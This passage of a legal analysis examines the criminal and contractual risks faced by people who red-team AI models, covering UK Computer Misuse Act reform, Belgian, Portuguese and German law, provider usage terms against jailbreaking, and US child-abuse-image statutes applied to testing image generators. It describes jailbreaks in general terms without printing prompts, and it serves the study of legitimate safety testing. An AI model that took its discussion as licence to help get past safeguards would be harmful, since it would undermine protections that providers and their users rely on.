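Section 3 is a weaker basis for a charge. A prosecutor could argue that the jailbreak temporarily impaired the program by stopping it from refusing, but tester A could respond with the same argument they would use against a damage claim under the CFAA.

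Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act could matter more once someone publishes their findings. A saved prompt is electronic data, so if jailbreaking is an offense under section 1, releasing a working prompt could mean supplying an article that others are likely to use to commit that offense. The person publishing could reduce that risk by describing the weakness without printing the prompt. Using a provider whose servers are abroad would not protect them, because the Act applies to someone who acts from Britain.

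Tester C controls access to her own machine, so prompting the model on it breaks none of these sections.

Prosecutors may still decide that a case against a well-meaning tester is not in the public interest. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a researcher who had entered a criminal's network said that a senior police officer had offered this reassurance. Others told the outlet that nobody could build a business or get insurance on that basis. An investigation can also do harm without a prosecution. The security consultant Simon Whittaker told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after someone wrongly linked his research to WannaCry, a worldwide attack in 2017.

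### The campaign for a defense

CyberUp, a coalition of security companies and their supporters, has campaigned since 2020 to add a defense to the Act. That year it found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later recommended a public-interest defense, according to a campaign briefing published by UK Parliament.

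In January 2024 the Labour Party, then in opposition, tried to change the definition of unauthorized access, but Parliament did not adopt its amendment. The amendment, printed in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 52* (2024), would have protected someone who reasonably believed that the owner would have consented if they had known about the access and the reasons for it. Tester A could hardly hold that belief about a provider whose terms forbid what he did, unless the provider also invited reports of jailbreaks.

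Other amendments would have acquitted defendants who proved that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or "justified as being in the public interest". The public-interest ground would suit tester A best, because it does not require him to have looked for a security flaw. Ministers and some peers have objected to its breadth. In January 2025 Vallance, by then science minister, opposed amendments to a data bill, saying they could give criminals a loophole. Their sponsor, Lord Holmes, withdrew them at Vallance's request, as the campaign reported in *Campaign responds to withdrawal of amendment to update Computer Misuse Act*.

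The government changed its position in December 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had promised a defense that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities" if they met certain safeguards. He later said in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), that reform must not weaken the police's ability to act against cybercriminals.

In February 2026, opposition parties proposed two new clauses that would have required reviews of the Computer Misuse Act. According to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), a minister replied that the government was already preparing a limited defense to section 1, and the sponsor of one clause withdrew it. A defense limited to section 1 would leave testers open to prosecution for the Act's impairment and tools offenses.

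The broader version came back to the House of Lords in March. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Coffey accepted the crime-prevention ground but thought people used "public interest" to justify too much. Lord Fuller called the amendment "a hackers' charter" and warned that it would excuse automated attacks by AI. His worry is reasonable where a defense protects anyone who claims a good purpose, but it has less force where the defense also limits what the tester may do and requires her to report what she finds, as the Belgian and Portuguese laws do.

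### What the National Security Bill would do

The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, placed the reform in a National Security Bill. *The King's Speech 2026*, the briefing notes from the Prime Minister's Office, says the bill will update the Act and "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". It does not mention a statutory defense. It is more specific about police powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order to control cybercriminals' behavior.

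Eight days later, The Record published details of the planned defense, citing several people the government had briefed. The defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and a researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, without confirming it was real. She would also have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4% of the sector's nearly 70,000 workers.

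She would also have to do the work herself rather than direct others to do it. The Record's sources said this would conflict with normal practice, in which senior staff supervise juniors or automated tools. The proposals did not specify whether work by an AI agent would count as the researcher's own. The government reportedly fears that a broader defense would give attackers legal cover. The Home Office said it was still refining the plan.

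Tester A would meet almost none of the conditions. Even if he were accredited, he would be talking to a model, which is not scanning in the usual sense. He would also have to stop at the first sign of a flaw, which would defeat his purpose because the output is his evidence.

In May the government had published no draft, and The Record, in *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*, expected the bill later in the year. In July the campaign still called it "forthcoming" in *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. A police official quoted in Poireault's (2026) *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* expected the new orders in late 2027 or early 2028. The government that made the promise has since left office. Ghazi's (2026) *What is Before Parliament?* describes Parliament's first scrutiny, in September, of its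 successor under Andy Burnham. Until Parliament enacts a defense and it takes effect, the existing Act still applies to testers.

Two other measures have similar names or subjects. The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which became law on July 8, concerns groups that work for hostile states. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill places security duties on companies, and the February clauses were attempts to add a review of the 1990 Act to it.

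According to Poireault, the risk orders would let the authorities restrict suspects before there is enough evidence to prosecute, and a breach could lead to prison. Police want the orders for dangerous offenders, but if Parliament passes them with only a narrow defense, a tester under investigation could face restrictions on her work without a trial.

### Belgium and Portugal

Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without permission, and it revised the conditions in a law of April 2024. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law by decree in December 2025. Both countries regulate how the researcher behaves and don't require a professional qualification.

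| | Belgium | Portugal | British plan, as The Record reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone without fraudulent intent or intent to harm | Anyone who seeks no gain beyond normal professional pay | Accredited British nationals |
| Permitted testing | What is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | What is necessary to detect the flaw, without disrupting services or altering data | Scanning, which must stop at the first flaw |
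| Reporting | A brief report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, to the system's operator and the national cybersecurity center | An immediate report to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center | Not disclosed |
| Afterwards | Publication only with the center's consent | Data kept confidential and deleted within 10 days of the fix | Not disclosed |

Both laws protect the search for a "vulnerability", but it is uncertain whether that term covers a model writing something harmful when asked. The EU directive behind them, NIS2, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as something that could harm computer systems, their users "and other persons". A weakness that lets a prompt extract another customer's data from a chatbot easily fits these definitions.

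Tester A could argue that his does too, because a weakness in the chatbot lets people produce false medical advice that harms readers. But the directive is about the security of networks and systems, and his jailbreak leaves the provider's system as secure as before. A court could decide that the flaw he found was in the content, not the security. The argument is stronger for a jailbreak that obtains working attack code, since someone could use the code against other systems.

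Some of the conditions are also awkward for AI testing. Portugal forbids social engineering, which normally means deceiving people, and a court would have to decide whether the ban covers persuading a model. Its deadline for deleting data runs from when the weakness is fixed, but a developer may reduce a weakness gradually over several versions of a model. Tester A plans to publish his findings after reporting them, but in Belgium he would also need the cybersecurity center's agreement.

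Neither exemption covers offenses based on the output itself, just as a company's promise not to sue does not. The exemptions also do not bind prosecutors in other countries, so a tester in Brussels who attacks a chatbot hosted in Virginia could still face a claim under the CFAA.

### Germany, and tester A there

British campaigners often say that other countries treat researchers better. Germany is a doubtful example, although The Record reports that industry cites it as one. Under Section 202a of its Criminal Code, anyone who gains unauthorized access to specially secured data not intended for them, by overcoming the security, faces up to three years in prison.

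The security need not be strong. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found a password in plain text in a company's software and used it to open a database holding other customers' data. The company's negligence did not excuse him, and a higher court upheld the conviction that November.

That same month the justice ministry published a draft that would have exempted people who intend to find a flaw and report it, if the access was necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed.

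Even without such an exemption, tester A would have a better case in Germany than in Britain. Section 202a covers only data that are stored or in transmission, and the vaccine article did not exist until the model generated it. The provider's system then sent it to him, as it sends all users the answers to their own prompts. The model's refusals restrict what text it generates, but they do not secure an existing file against him. As under the CFAA, his case would be weaker if he extracted stored data. The authorities also normally need a complaint from the victim, unless they see a special public interest in prosecuting.

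Section 202c punishes people who prepare such offenses by making or distributing passwords or programs designed to commit them. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a program is not covered just because criminals could also use it. A prompt in ordinary German is probably not a program, and if using it does not violate section 202a, publishing it does not prepare a violation. Tester A could therefore publish his prompt with less risk under Germany's tools offense than under Britain's.

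## Breach of the provider's terms, and what providers do about it

A jailbreak usually breaches the user's contract with the provider, even when it violates no hacking law. The provider can close the account, claim damages, or ask a court for an injunction ordering the user to stop.

### The clauses that catch testers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second ban could apply to a tester who never gets past a safeguard, because it covers any safety test that OpenAI did not ask for. The same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its limits on training other models. A benchmark that counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests is both an evaluation and a safety test, and the policy does not specify which rule applies.

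Anthropic is less strict, since it forbids jailbreaking only without prior authorization. Its current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic adds that hitting a block is not in itself a violation, which helps a tester who asks once and stops when refused. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" but lets Google make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* repeat the ban for developers. For open-weight models, the equivalent rules come in a license, such as Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

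| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned, like unsolicited safety testing | Banned without prior authorization | Banned | Banned if intentional |
| Automated use | Consumers may not extract output by program | Consumers may not use bots or scripts without permission | API users may not extract or replicate the model | No specific limit |
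| Training other models on output | Banned if they are meant to replace OpenAI's | Banned without prior authorization | Banned if they compete with Google's | Allowed, with naming rules |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Prior authorization, and verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences | At Google's discretion | None stated |

Tester A breaks the first rule with any of the three hosted providers, unless Google makes an exception for him. He may also break a content rule. Anthropic forbids users from creating false medical information, so his vaccine article is a violation even if nobody else reads it. Google's corresponding rule covers misleading health claims made "in order to deceive", but he isn't trying to deceive anyone.

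A clause in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) could also apply to his publication. It forbids conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause covers an accurate report of an embarrassing flaw. A court might read it more narrowly, since the rest of the sentence concerns people who interfere with the service or create legal liability.

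### Losing the account

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke the terms or the usage policies. According to the help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google warns the user first but may restrict their whole Google account after repeated violations. A tester who uses her everyday Google account therefore risks losing access to her email and documents as well as the chatbot.

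Account bans are common, and Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The best evidence on how bans affect researchers comes from a March 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, who wrote that Midjourney suspended accounts more than any other company they knew of. Midjourney suspended one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, over his plagiarism tests without warning or explanation. Such suspensions soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars in nonrefundable fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. OpenAI, by contrast, often enforced its rules loosely.

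The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so it gives no count, and readers cannot learn the companies' side. Its account of the wider effects relies on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder attacks than they might have, testing text when images would have been more revealing, or showing their findings only to close contacts. This sample leaves out people the terms deterred from starting, so it could understate the problem.

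Procedures have improved since then, at least formally. According to the paper, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process in 2024. Anthropic and Google now offer appeals too. But an appeal mainly helps someone the provider suspended by mistake, so it would probably do little for Tester A, who did what the provider thinks he did.

Testers can also face action from companies whose models they have never used. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in December 2025 Reddit closed a forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks, under a rule that usually concerns interference with the normal use of Reddit. It also reported that X had changed its terms to expressly forbid "jailbreaking" from January 15, 2026.

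### Why damages are usually small

A provider that sues for damages has to prove the amount of its loss with reasonable certainty. Contract damages are meant to put the provider where it would have been if the user had kept to the terms. Tester A's conversation used a trivial amount of computing time. The provider could also claim its engineers' hours, but Tester A would answer, as he would to a claim of loss under the CFAA, that they were improving a weak product. California law, which governs OpenAI's consumer terms, does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

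A company can avoid having to prove the amount of its losses by setting damages in its terms. X's 2024 terms charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. OpenAI's consumer terms set no such amount.

Businesses and API customers sign a different contract. OpenAI's May 2025 version caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to willful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate jailbreak qualifies. A customer who bypasses safety measures also loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. So a research group that tests through the API can owe more than a year's fees if something goes badly wrong, though OpenAI would still have to prove the loss.

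Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses and legal fees arising from an actual or alleged breach. American courts often read such clauses as applying to claims by third parties. If a tester publishes a defamatory output and the person it describes sues Anthropic, the tester could owe far more under the clause than in ordinary damages.

A provider that could recover only small damages can still seek an injunction, which courts grant where money would be an inadequate remedy. OpenAI sends most consumer disputes to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, but it keeps the right to ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. A judge could order tester A to stay off the chatbot, and he would risk punishment for contempt if he returned. An order against publishing his findings would be much harder to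 get, because American courts rarely restrain speech in advance. If the dispute goes to arbitration, a ruling on the tester's breach might never become public, which may help explain why there is still so little law on the subject.

### Contract claims against critics

Social media companies used their terms against researchers before AI companies did. In October 2020, Facebook told a team at New York University to shut down Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw. The team continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Facebook cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission's acting head of consumer protection replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research. Facebook never sued, so the researchers lost their access without a court examining the company's reasons.

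In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, alleging among other things that the group had breached X's terms by scraping posts. X claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to the reports. It would have needed something like a defamation claim, in which the First Amendment gives defendants protections, and it had not brought one.

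X appealed, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Still, an AI company whose customers left after reading tester A's findings would face the same objection. The company would do better to claim only the costs he caused before he published, which are smaller.

OpenAI has also invoked its terms to discredit evidence. In February 2024 it asked a court in Manhattan to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright suit, and said the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to Carrier Management (2024), OpenAI accused the Times of using "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms, but did not name the "hired gun" who supposedly wrote them. In the brief, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI said there were tens of thousands of attempts and blamed a bug it had promised to address. OpenAI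 also said the Times had to upload specific articles to get their text back, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024).

According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the Times replied that the opening words or sentences of its articles were enough to elicit the rest. The newspaper also said that OpenAI was treating the detection of its own theft as wrongdoing. In April 2025 the judge let most of the newspaper's claims proceed.

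OpenAI used the word "hack" in that filing for rhetorical effect, since a motion to dismiss does not seek damages for breach of contract. Its point about effort is stronger, because output that appears once in ten thousand attempts is weak evidence of what ordinary users see. But red teamers look for rare failures on purpose, and a log of thousands of prompts that didn't produce one would let a provider make the same argument against them. A tester can weaken that argument by publishing the failure rate along with the failure.

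### False names and fraud

Some tests only work if the provider does not know who is asking. For its 2025 report *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds to see what ChatGPT would tell them about self-harm, drugs and eating disorders. OpenAI and Anthropic both require accurate registration details, so an invented birth date breaches their terms before the tester sends a prompt. Anthropic also forbids opening a second account to get around a ban, or several accounts to avoid detection.

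A lie can also be fraud, a risk that the 2025 paper *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* accused the field of neglecting. In a civil case, the provider again has to show that the lie caused it a loss. Criminal law can be stricter. The federal wire fraud statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can be guilty even if he did not intend to cause the victim financial loss. A tester who gave a false name could not defend herself just by showing that she paid the full subscription price.

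She would have better arguments. The false statement must be material, meaning it could affect the provider's decision, and a provider that gives accounts to anyone with an email address may struggle to show that a name mattered. She must also have sought money or property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court held that information a company needs to make its decisions is not property for this purpose, and a user's identity looks like the same kind of information. Lying to get free research credits would be riskier, because she would otherwise have had to pay for them.

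If the provider bans tester A and he comes back under an invented name, he risks a hacking claim for using the service after his account was revoked, and possibly a fraud claim for giving a false name.

### When testing looks like copying

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. To the provider, it can look like a large red-teaming exercise, in which a program sends thousands of similar prompts and saves every reply. OpenAI says it bans distillation because the new model can gain abilities without the safeguards that accompanied them.

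The resemblance matters most when testers reuse or publish their data. OpenAI's rules cover labels, scores and rankings as well as answers, and they apply even if the supplier of the material does not train the model. They also cover output from an evaluation that is "later used or supplied" for training. Suppose tester C asks an OpenAI model to grade the answers of her open-weight model and posts the grades online, and a rival company trains on them. She meant to publish research, but OpenAI could say that she supplied training signals to a competitor. The rules seem aimed at people who do this knowingly, though their wording does not clearly require knowledge.

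Anthropic's ban is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it covers training any AI model on Claude's output without authorization. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude and trains a harmful-text filter on the results without authorization would breach it. She would be safer under OpenAI's rule unless her filter competes with one OpenAI offers, because a filter is not obviously a substitute for the company's models.

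Using scripts can be a separate breach. On a consumer account, OpenAI forbids programs that extract output and Anthropic forbids most automated access, so a tester who wants to send thousands of prompts should use the API, which is built for automated use. She would still need permission for the jailbreaks. Spreading the prompts over several accounts to escape a rate limit would break another rule and make her look more like someone trying to copy the model.

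### The case for strict terms

Providers can see a user's prompts but not her motives. A fraudster and tester A might type the same words, and if research excused a jailbreak, the fraudster would claim to be a researcher. A jailbreak that a tester publishes also works for other people until the provider fixes it. Longpre and colleagues, who want the terms changed, accept that providers wrote them to deter malicious users and that it is hard to distinguish those users from researchers cheaply.

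Critics object that the burden falls on the wrong people, because researchers who follow the rules stop looking for weaknesses that criminals go on using. Exceptions for approved researchers don't solve this, because each company decides whom to approve. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. In 2024, researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at the company helped them get into its programs.

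The providers' argument justifies fast suspensions better than it justifies lawsuits. A company under attack must act before it learns who is behind an account, but by the time it considers suing, it can find out whether the person reported the flaw. Some providers have promised not to sue or suspend researchers who meet certain conditions.

### Open-weight licenses

Tester C has no account for a provider to close, but she may still be breaching Meta's license. Meta's policy forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" in Llama 4. Getting the model past its refusals seems to count as circumvention, even on her own machine. She could reply that Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) expressly lets users modify the model, and that permission to modify it must include some changes to how it answers. But the license makes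 that permission subject to the policy, so Meta has the stronger argument.

Meta may end the license for any breach, and she would then have to delete the model and stop using it. That duty covers the model and its documentation, not her saved outputs, so she could keep her results but couldn't rerun the experiment if someone challenged them. Meta would first have to learn what she did, most likely from her own paper.

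If she kept using the model after that, Meta could try a copyright claim, which can bring fixed statutory damages without proof of loss. The claim depends on copyright protecting model weights, which is doubtful because an automated training process, rather than a person, sets their values.

Two other terms affect particular testers. The license ends if the user sues Meta on the ground that Llama or its output infringes her rights, so an artist who tests the model for copies of her own work loses the right to use it if she sues over what she finds. Meta's policy also withholds the license for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union, so a researcher living in Brussels who downloads one to test it is using it without a license rather than breaching one.

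Tester C can avoid most of this by choosing another model. Google's Gemma 4 and the open-weight Qwen models since Qwen3 use the Apache 2.0 license, and DeepSeek has used the MIT license since its R1 model, according to veda.ng. These are standard software licenses with no list of forbidden uses, so a jailbreak does not breach them. She should check that the model has a license, because the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* found that nearly 60% of models labeled "open" have none. Without a license, a user has no clear permission to copy or attack the model.

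## Sexual images of children: the law in the United States

Testers run their greatest criminal risk when they check whether a model will produce sexual images of children. Federal law punishes making, receiving or keeping such an image, whereas with most other prohibited output any crime lies in how the tester got access or what she did with the result. The law also punishes attempts, so a tester who tries to obtain an image may have committed a crime even if the model refuses. Neither of the two main statutes contains a general exception for research, and the Safehouse ruling shows that a good motive helps little without one.

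The statutes use the term "child pornography". Courts and child protection groups increasingly prefer "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM.

### The two main federal statutes

The first, section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, sets a prison term of 5 to 20 years for anyone who knowingly receives or distributes child pornography. The maximum for knowingly possessing it, or accessing it "with intent to view", is 10 years, or 20 if an image involves a child under 12 or prepubescent. An image from a hosted model reaches the tester over the internet, so prosecutors could charge her with receipt, which carries the five-year minimum, and not just with possession.

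Section 2256(8) defines child pornography as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that falls into one of three categories:

- an image whose production involved a real minor
- a computer image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor
- an image created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part

Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count as "indistinguishable". A defendant charged over a realistic image can also be acquitted by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. She must give notice of this defense at least 14 days before trial, and she cannot use it if the image shows an identifiable child.

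Congress wrote that defense in 2003, before image generators existed, and did not address a model that learned partly from photographs of real abuse. A prosecutor could argue that such a model "uses" the children in those photographs. A Stanford study found more than 3,000 suspected CSAM entries in LAION-5B, a dataset developers commonly use to train image generators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. A tester who did not train the model would struggle to prove what its training data contained.

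The second statute, section 1466A, covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings and cartoons (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1466A*). The child depicted does not have to exist, but the image normally has to be obscene. As under section 2252A, the penalty is 5 to 20 years in prison for producing, distributing or receiving an image and up to 10 years for possessing one. Producing an image is a crime under this section even if the person never intends to show it to anyone.

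A work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A researcher might claim scientific value for her test images, but a court would probably consider the value of the images rather than the value of the study. Another branch of section 1466A covers images of certain graphic acts and requires only that the image lack serious value. A federal trial court in Iowa found that branch unconstitutional in 2008.

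### What the First Amendment protects

The second statute exists because the Supreme Court struck down part of an earlier law. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had held that sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, whether or not they are obscene, because making them abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states punish people for possessing such images at home.

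Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down this extension as overbroad because it covered images that involved no real child and were not obscene. Neither harm to a victim nor the rules on obscenity could justify banning them. The government had argued that offenders would use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would encourage abuse, and that prosecutors would be unable to tell real images from fake ones. The Court rejected each argument and wrote that speech does not lose its protection "merely because it resembles" unlawful speech. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which relies on obscenity.

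In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court did not rule on sexual images made by altering innocent photographs of real children. It observed that such images affect the interests of those children and are closer to the material in *Ferber*. Several appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such images. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, makes a similar distinction, writing that some AI-generated material is protected speech but faked pornographic images of teenage girls are not.

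The Constitution protects the possession of obscene material only in the home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man after police found three reels of obscene film in his house. It held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for having it at home. Under later decisions, this right does not extend to buying obscene material, importing it or sending it across state lines.

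### United States v. Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to produce hundreds of realistic sexual images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2024, it warned that using AI to produce sexually explicit depictions of children is illegal. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* but kept the others.

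The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed that dismissal on August 25, 2026. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote that the court had "some concerns" about the line set by the precedents but was not free to change it. The government had conceded that the images showed no actual child, so *Osborne* did not apply. It then argued that virtual images help offenders groom children, normalize abuse, sustain a market for real material and complicate prosecutions. The judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected these arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. That decision left room for evidence of a stronger link between virtual images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its old brief.

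The ruling covers only possession at home, as applied to Anderegg, and binds only federal courts in three states. The government appealed only the dismissed charge, so the Seventh Circuit did not review the trial judge's refusal to dismiss the production charge. Anderegg can therefore still go to prison for making images that he has a constitutional right to keep. This distinction fits *Stanley*, which was about a man who owned films, not one who made them. A defense lawyer might still call it artificial when a person makes and stores an image on the same laptop within seconds.

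The ruling may also not last. In a concurrence, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They also raised an argument the government had not made, that if developers train models on real abuse images, demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones. That was the concern behind *Osborne*. In November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) also urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government had until November 23 to seek Supreme Court review, unless a request for rehearing or an extension moved that date. No petition appears to have become public.

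Courts have been less receptive outside the home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the defendant challenged his conviction for receiving obscene anime images, arguing that they showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. In March, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to review the conviction, which they describe as resting on a hand-drawn cartoon.

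| Output | Federal law on making or receiving it | Keeping it privately at home |
|---|---|---|
| Image of an identifiable child | Section 2252A covers receiving it, or making it in order to distribute it. Section 1466A covers making it if it is obscene | A crime |
| Realistic image of an invented child | A crime under section 1466A if obscene. Section 2252A also covers it, unless the defendant proves that no real minor was used | Protected in the Seventh Circuit and unsettled elsewhere |
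| Drawing or cartoon | A crime under section 1466A if obscene | The Seventh Circuit's reasoning would protect it |
| Text | Outside both statutes, but sending or receiving obscene text online can be a crime | Protected by *Stanley* |

A sexual story about a child is not child pornography under federal law, because the definition requires a visual depiction, but it can still be obscene. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit upheld a man's convictions for sending and receiving emails that contained only text. A tester who obtains such a story from a hosted model has received it over the internet, so she still faces some legal risk, though less than if she had obtained an image.

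### Unexpected images and the duty to report

A tester can obtain an illegal image without looking for one. Sections 2252A and 1466A contain matching defenses for people in that position. Each defense is available to someone who had fewer than three images and who promptly and in good faith either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave the agency access to the images. In the meantime, the person may not keep the images or let anyone else see them.

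Research practice conflicts with almost every part of this defense. Testers save their outputs, show them to colleagues and run a prompt many times to measure how often it works. An automated test could exceed the limit of two images in seconds. The defense also applies only to possession, so it would not protect someone against a charge of receiving or producing the same picture.

Section 2258A separately requires online service providers, but not individual testers, to report apparent CSAM they learn of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Providers do not have to search for it. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, they have had to preserve what they report for a year. The possession defense calls for a report to a law enforcement agency, and NCMEC is a nonprofit, so a CyberTipline report alone might not be enough for an individual relying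 on that defense.

According to *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, companies must report illegal content even when it comes up in red teaming. The group has written a standard template for such reports, which explains that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This should save investigators some work. Pfefferkorn warned in 2024 that platforms would report every AI-generated image, lawful or not, to a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year. But the template gives no immunity, and federal law limits a provider's liability for making and preserving reports, not for creating the image.

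### How the law applies to testers B and C

Tester B, the crowdworker, asks only for pictures of adults, so his main protection is the requirement that he act "knowingly". In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors using a closely related statute must prove the defendant knew the performers were minors. The first time an explicit picture of an apparent child appears on his screen, Tester B has not knowingly received it.

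His position weakens if he learns that a certain kind of prompt regularly produces figures who look like children and he keeps using it, because a prosecutor could argue that he knew what he would get. Courts can also treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge. A generated person has no birth date, so a jury would have to decide whether the picture depicts a minor.

The possession defense is poorly suited to a tester's job. The vendor's software stores a copy of every picture, so he cannot destroy them all, and showing one to a supervisor counts as letting someone else see it. He depends on the vendor to decide beforehand who will report such images and who may open them. The Tech Coalition recommends that companies set up these procedures before testing starts. The vendor and the developer face more legal risk than he does if they ignore repeated warnings, because they keep the stored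 images.

These statutes do not concern Tester C if she runs a text model and never asks for sexual content about children. If she deliberately tests an open-weight image model for CSAM, working alone on her own machine does not protect her. Anderegg also used a model on his own laptop, and the government planned to satisfy the required link to interstate commerce by proving that the laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet.

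Each obscene image she made would support a charge of production, which carries a five-year minimum sentence, wherever in the country she worked. *Anderegg* would protect only saved copies that showed invented children and that she kept at home, not in a laboratory or university office, in one of the three states. Possessing such an image of a real, identifiable child would be illegal anywhere.

### What testers leave undone

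In 2024, Meta, Microsoft, Civitai and other companies committed to principles that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. The principles were written by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. Few companies have described how they do this testing. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, suggests that they may fear legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details.

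Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and her colleagues found in a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM that legal risk was hindering red teaming at mainstream AI companies. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits. The finding does not measure how many dangerous models reached the public as a result, and companies have an interest in blaming the law for tests they might have skipped anyway.

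Thorn, which has less reason to make excuses, gives a similar account. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer there, told Mithani that the organization would do more red teaming and research on particular models if it could. It holds back because nobody can tell which parts of the work are legally risky. Thorn also relies on partners who have authority to store and review CSAM. When one of its detection models performs badly, its engineers must wait for those partners to tell them why, whereas an ordinary team would look at the failures and try again.

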